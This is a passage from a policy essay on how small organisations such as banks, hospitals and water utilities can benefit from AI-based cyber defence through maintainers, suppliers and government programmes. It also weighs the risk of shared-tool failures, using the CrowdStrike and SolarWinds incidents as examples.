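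Making the winning system usable took surprisingly little effort. Chin and colleagues adapted its three main parts to their framework in just over eight person-days, though building the framework took further work. Running on one large computer, with at most $50 in AI fees per project, the adapted system found 10 new bugs in eight projects. Maintainers had fixed three and confirmed one, and had not yet replied about the other six.

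The organisers had put little money into this last step. Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, reported that each team could get another $200,000 to build its system into critical software. That comes to $1.4 million for seven teams, less than 5% of the contest's $30.5 million in prize money.

The Open Source Security Foundation has been the framework's permanent host since April 2026, and some of the tools are now finding real flaws. One team's system has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers have patched 36 of them. The winning team has found 25 flaws in 16 projects, and nine of those flaws have patches. These are good results, but the teams getting them built the tools themselves. Outsiders also need somebody who can judge the output. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports that 20 to 40% of 630 AI-written patches passed every automatic test but were still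 wrong.

A hospital without programmers is therefore unlikely to benefit from running such a system itself, but it can benefit if the maintainers of its software run one or if its suppliers build one into their products.

### Protection from a supplier

A small organisation can also pay a company to run the tools, which in effect shares them among the company's clients. Managed security providers watch many clients' networks from one place, and core-banking suppliers run the account records of thousands of small banks.

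Core-banking suppliers brought AI-enabled defence to many small institutions in 2026. *Jack Henry is using Google AI to defend 7,400 institutions* (Pape, 2026) describes one such supplier and notes that its rivals Fiserv and FIS had chosen OpenAI and Anthropic. A single supplier can reach far more organisations than Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which had about 200 members. The number of institutions covered does not measure how much safer they have become.

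Only 58% of community and mid-sized banks have the right to audit their IT provider, and many can't say what software their provider runs (Pape, 2026, *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech*). New York's bank regulator has acknowledged that a flaw in one vendor's software affected some of the firms it oversees (Pape, 2026, *New York bank regulator says vendor flaw hit its firms*).

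Customers who can't inspect a supplier also gain little by threatening to leave. *It will take more than an AI wand* (Vigna, 2026) explains why challengers struggle to win customers from the three dominant core-banking suppliers. *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that federal regulators took two actions on suppliers in September that reflect small banks' lack of bargaining power.

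A further problem with managed security is that, as in car repair, the expert who diagnoses the fault also sells the fix. Ke, Hui and Yue (2013), in *Information security as a credence good*, point out that a provider can misstate a client's risks because the client lacks the expertise to check.

Mandates may make this dependence worse. Hui, Hui and Yue (2012), in *Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement*, model a provider whose clients share some of its risk. In their model, a security requirement makes the provider work harder and serve more clients. More organisations get good protection, but they also become exposed to one another through the provider. If the requirement is high, society ends up worse off. This is less of a concern in core banking, where a few suppliers already dominate and a stricter rule can't concentrate the market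 much further. It matters more for small suppliers such as the marketing firm, which might all respond to a new mandate by hiring the same provider.

### When everyone's tool fails at once

The CrowdStrike outage began on 19 July 2024, when the company sent its customers a faulty file. Windows computers that loaded it crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. A firm that didn't use CrowdStrike's software would have kept working. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines went down, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

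The main objection to shared tools is that an outage can hit every user at once. Suppose 500 small banks each have a 10% chance of a serious break-in during a year. A managed provider cuts this to 3% but adds a 1% chance that its own failure harms all 500 at once. The expected number of banks harmed still falls, from 50 to about 20. The provider makes things worse overall only if a shared failure harms each bank more than about seven times as much as an isolated one. That is unlikely when banks have a slow manual alternative, as they did when a Fedwire supplier went offline. It is easier to imagine for hospitals, whose patients might have nowhere else to go.

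Staged updates make such failures smaller. CrowdStrike sent the faulty file to everyone at once, and afterwards promised to release such files in stages and give customers more control over timing. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. In the earlier example of a bank that loses an expected 0.8 for each day without a patch, waiting an hour adds only 0.03 to the expected loss, while a five-day test adds 4.

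Staging is much less useful against sabotage. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The code stayed inactive for as long as two weeks, so an hour's trial on a few machines would not have revealed it.

A good shared tool also needs a way to recover from its operator's mistakes. In January 2022, Let's Encrypt had to cancel about two million certificates because of an error in its checks. It has since introduced a way to tell websites' software to replace a certificate early, which can prevent an outage without any work by the site's owner.

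Using several suppliers is a more mixed remedy, because it helps when organisations can stand in for one another but does harm in a weakest-link case. If two suppliers each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, independently of each other, the chance that both fail is 0.01%, but the chance that at least one fails is about 2%. A city benefits if its hospitals use different products, because one supplier's failure would leave some hospitals open. But a bank that gives its customer list to two suppliers is at greater risk, since a leak from either would expose the list.

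The same reasoning applies to dependence on a few AI companies. The three core-banking suppliers chose different AI companies, so a failure at one company need not disable all three suppliers. But each bank still depends on the company its supplier chose. A tool that ran only on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have stopped working for all its users for nearly three weeks when Anthropic suspended those models in June 2026.

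A tool's maker can prepare for this much more easily than a small customer can. In the framework Chin and colleagues built, switching to another company's model means changing a configuration file, though the maker would still have to check that the tool works as well with the second model. Pape notes that existing supervisory guidance for American banks excludes AI that acts on its own, so it doesn't help much here.

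### Can frontier models become tools for small operators?

Ee and Kraprayoon propose a programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. The government would decide which defenders need help first, pay to turn frontier models into working tools, and deliver them to organisations that couldn't set them up alone. One way to prioritise is by reach, adding AI to the products of cloud companies and managed providers that already have many customers. This is probably the strongest part of the proposal, because small organisations would get protection through products they already use.

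Developing tools for particular sectors is riskier but could be worth a great deal. ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. Split equally among the roughly 6,000 American hospitals, that would be less than $7,000 each, which would buy very little. A single tool that worked in most hospitals could save each of them far more. Hospitals' equipment may vary too much for one tool to fit, so the programme involves equipment makers and hospital IT staff, and one team is building a simulated hospital for tests.

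Ee and Kraprayoon also want the government to promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which could close the funding gap. In the five-organisation example, a vendor that expects only 0.3 in sales won't build a tool that costs 0.6, even though it would be worth 1.16 to the group. A guaranteed purchase of more than 0.3 would make the tool profitable to build. However, the standard would reflect the government's own networks, and federal agencies have security staff. A tool that suits them may be useless to a water utility with one part-time technician, so testing against the standard should include organisations like that.

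CSIS recommends that technology companies release some of their defensive tools as open source. Judging by the AI Cyber Challenge, this is unlikely to help much unless somebody also pays to maintain the tools and build them into products. CSIS's case for cloud services is more persuasive, because small firms that use them can expect the same standard of defence as large corporations. If the marketing firm moved its customer list to such a service, the cloud company would patch the servers. But a criminal with an employee's password could still open the list, and CSIS acknowledges that the connection to the cloud remains a weak point.

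Some operators need people more than software, and Ee and Kraprayoon propose sending engineers to work alongside them. An engineer who costs $200,000 a year and spends a week at each site could visit about 50 water utilities a year, at $4,000 each. Reaching all 45,000 small American water systems within a year would take 900 engineers and $180 million. That is less than states and cities have requested for one year of cybersecurity grants, though finding the engineers would probably be harder than finding the money.
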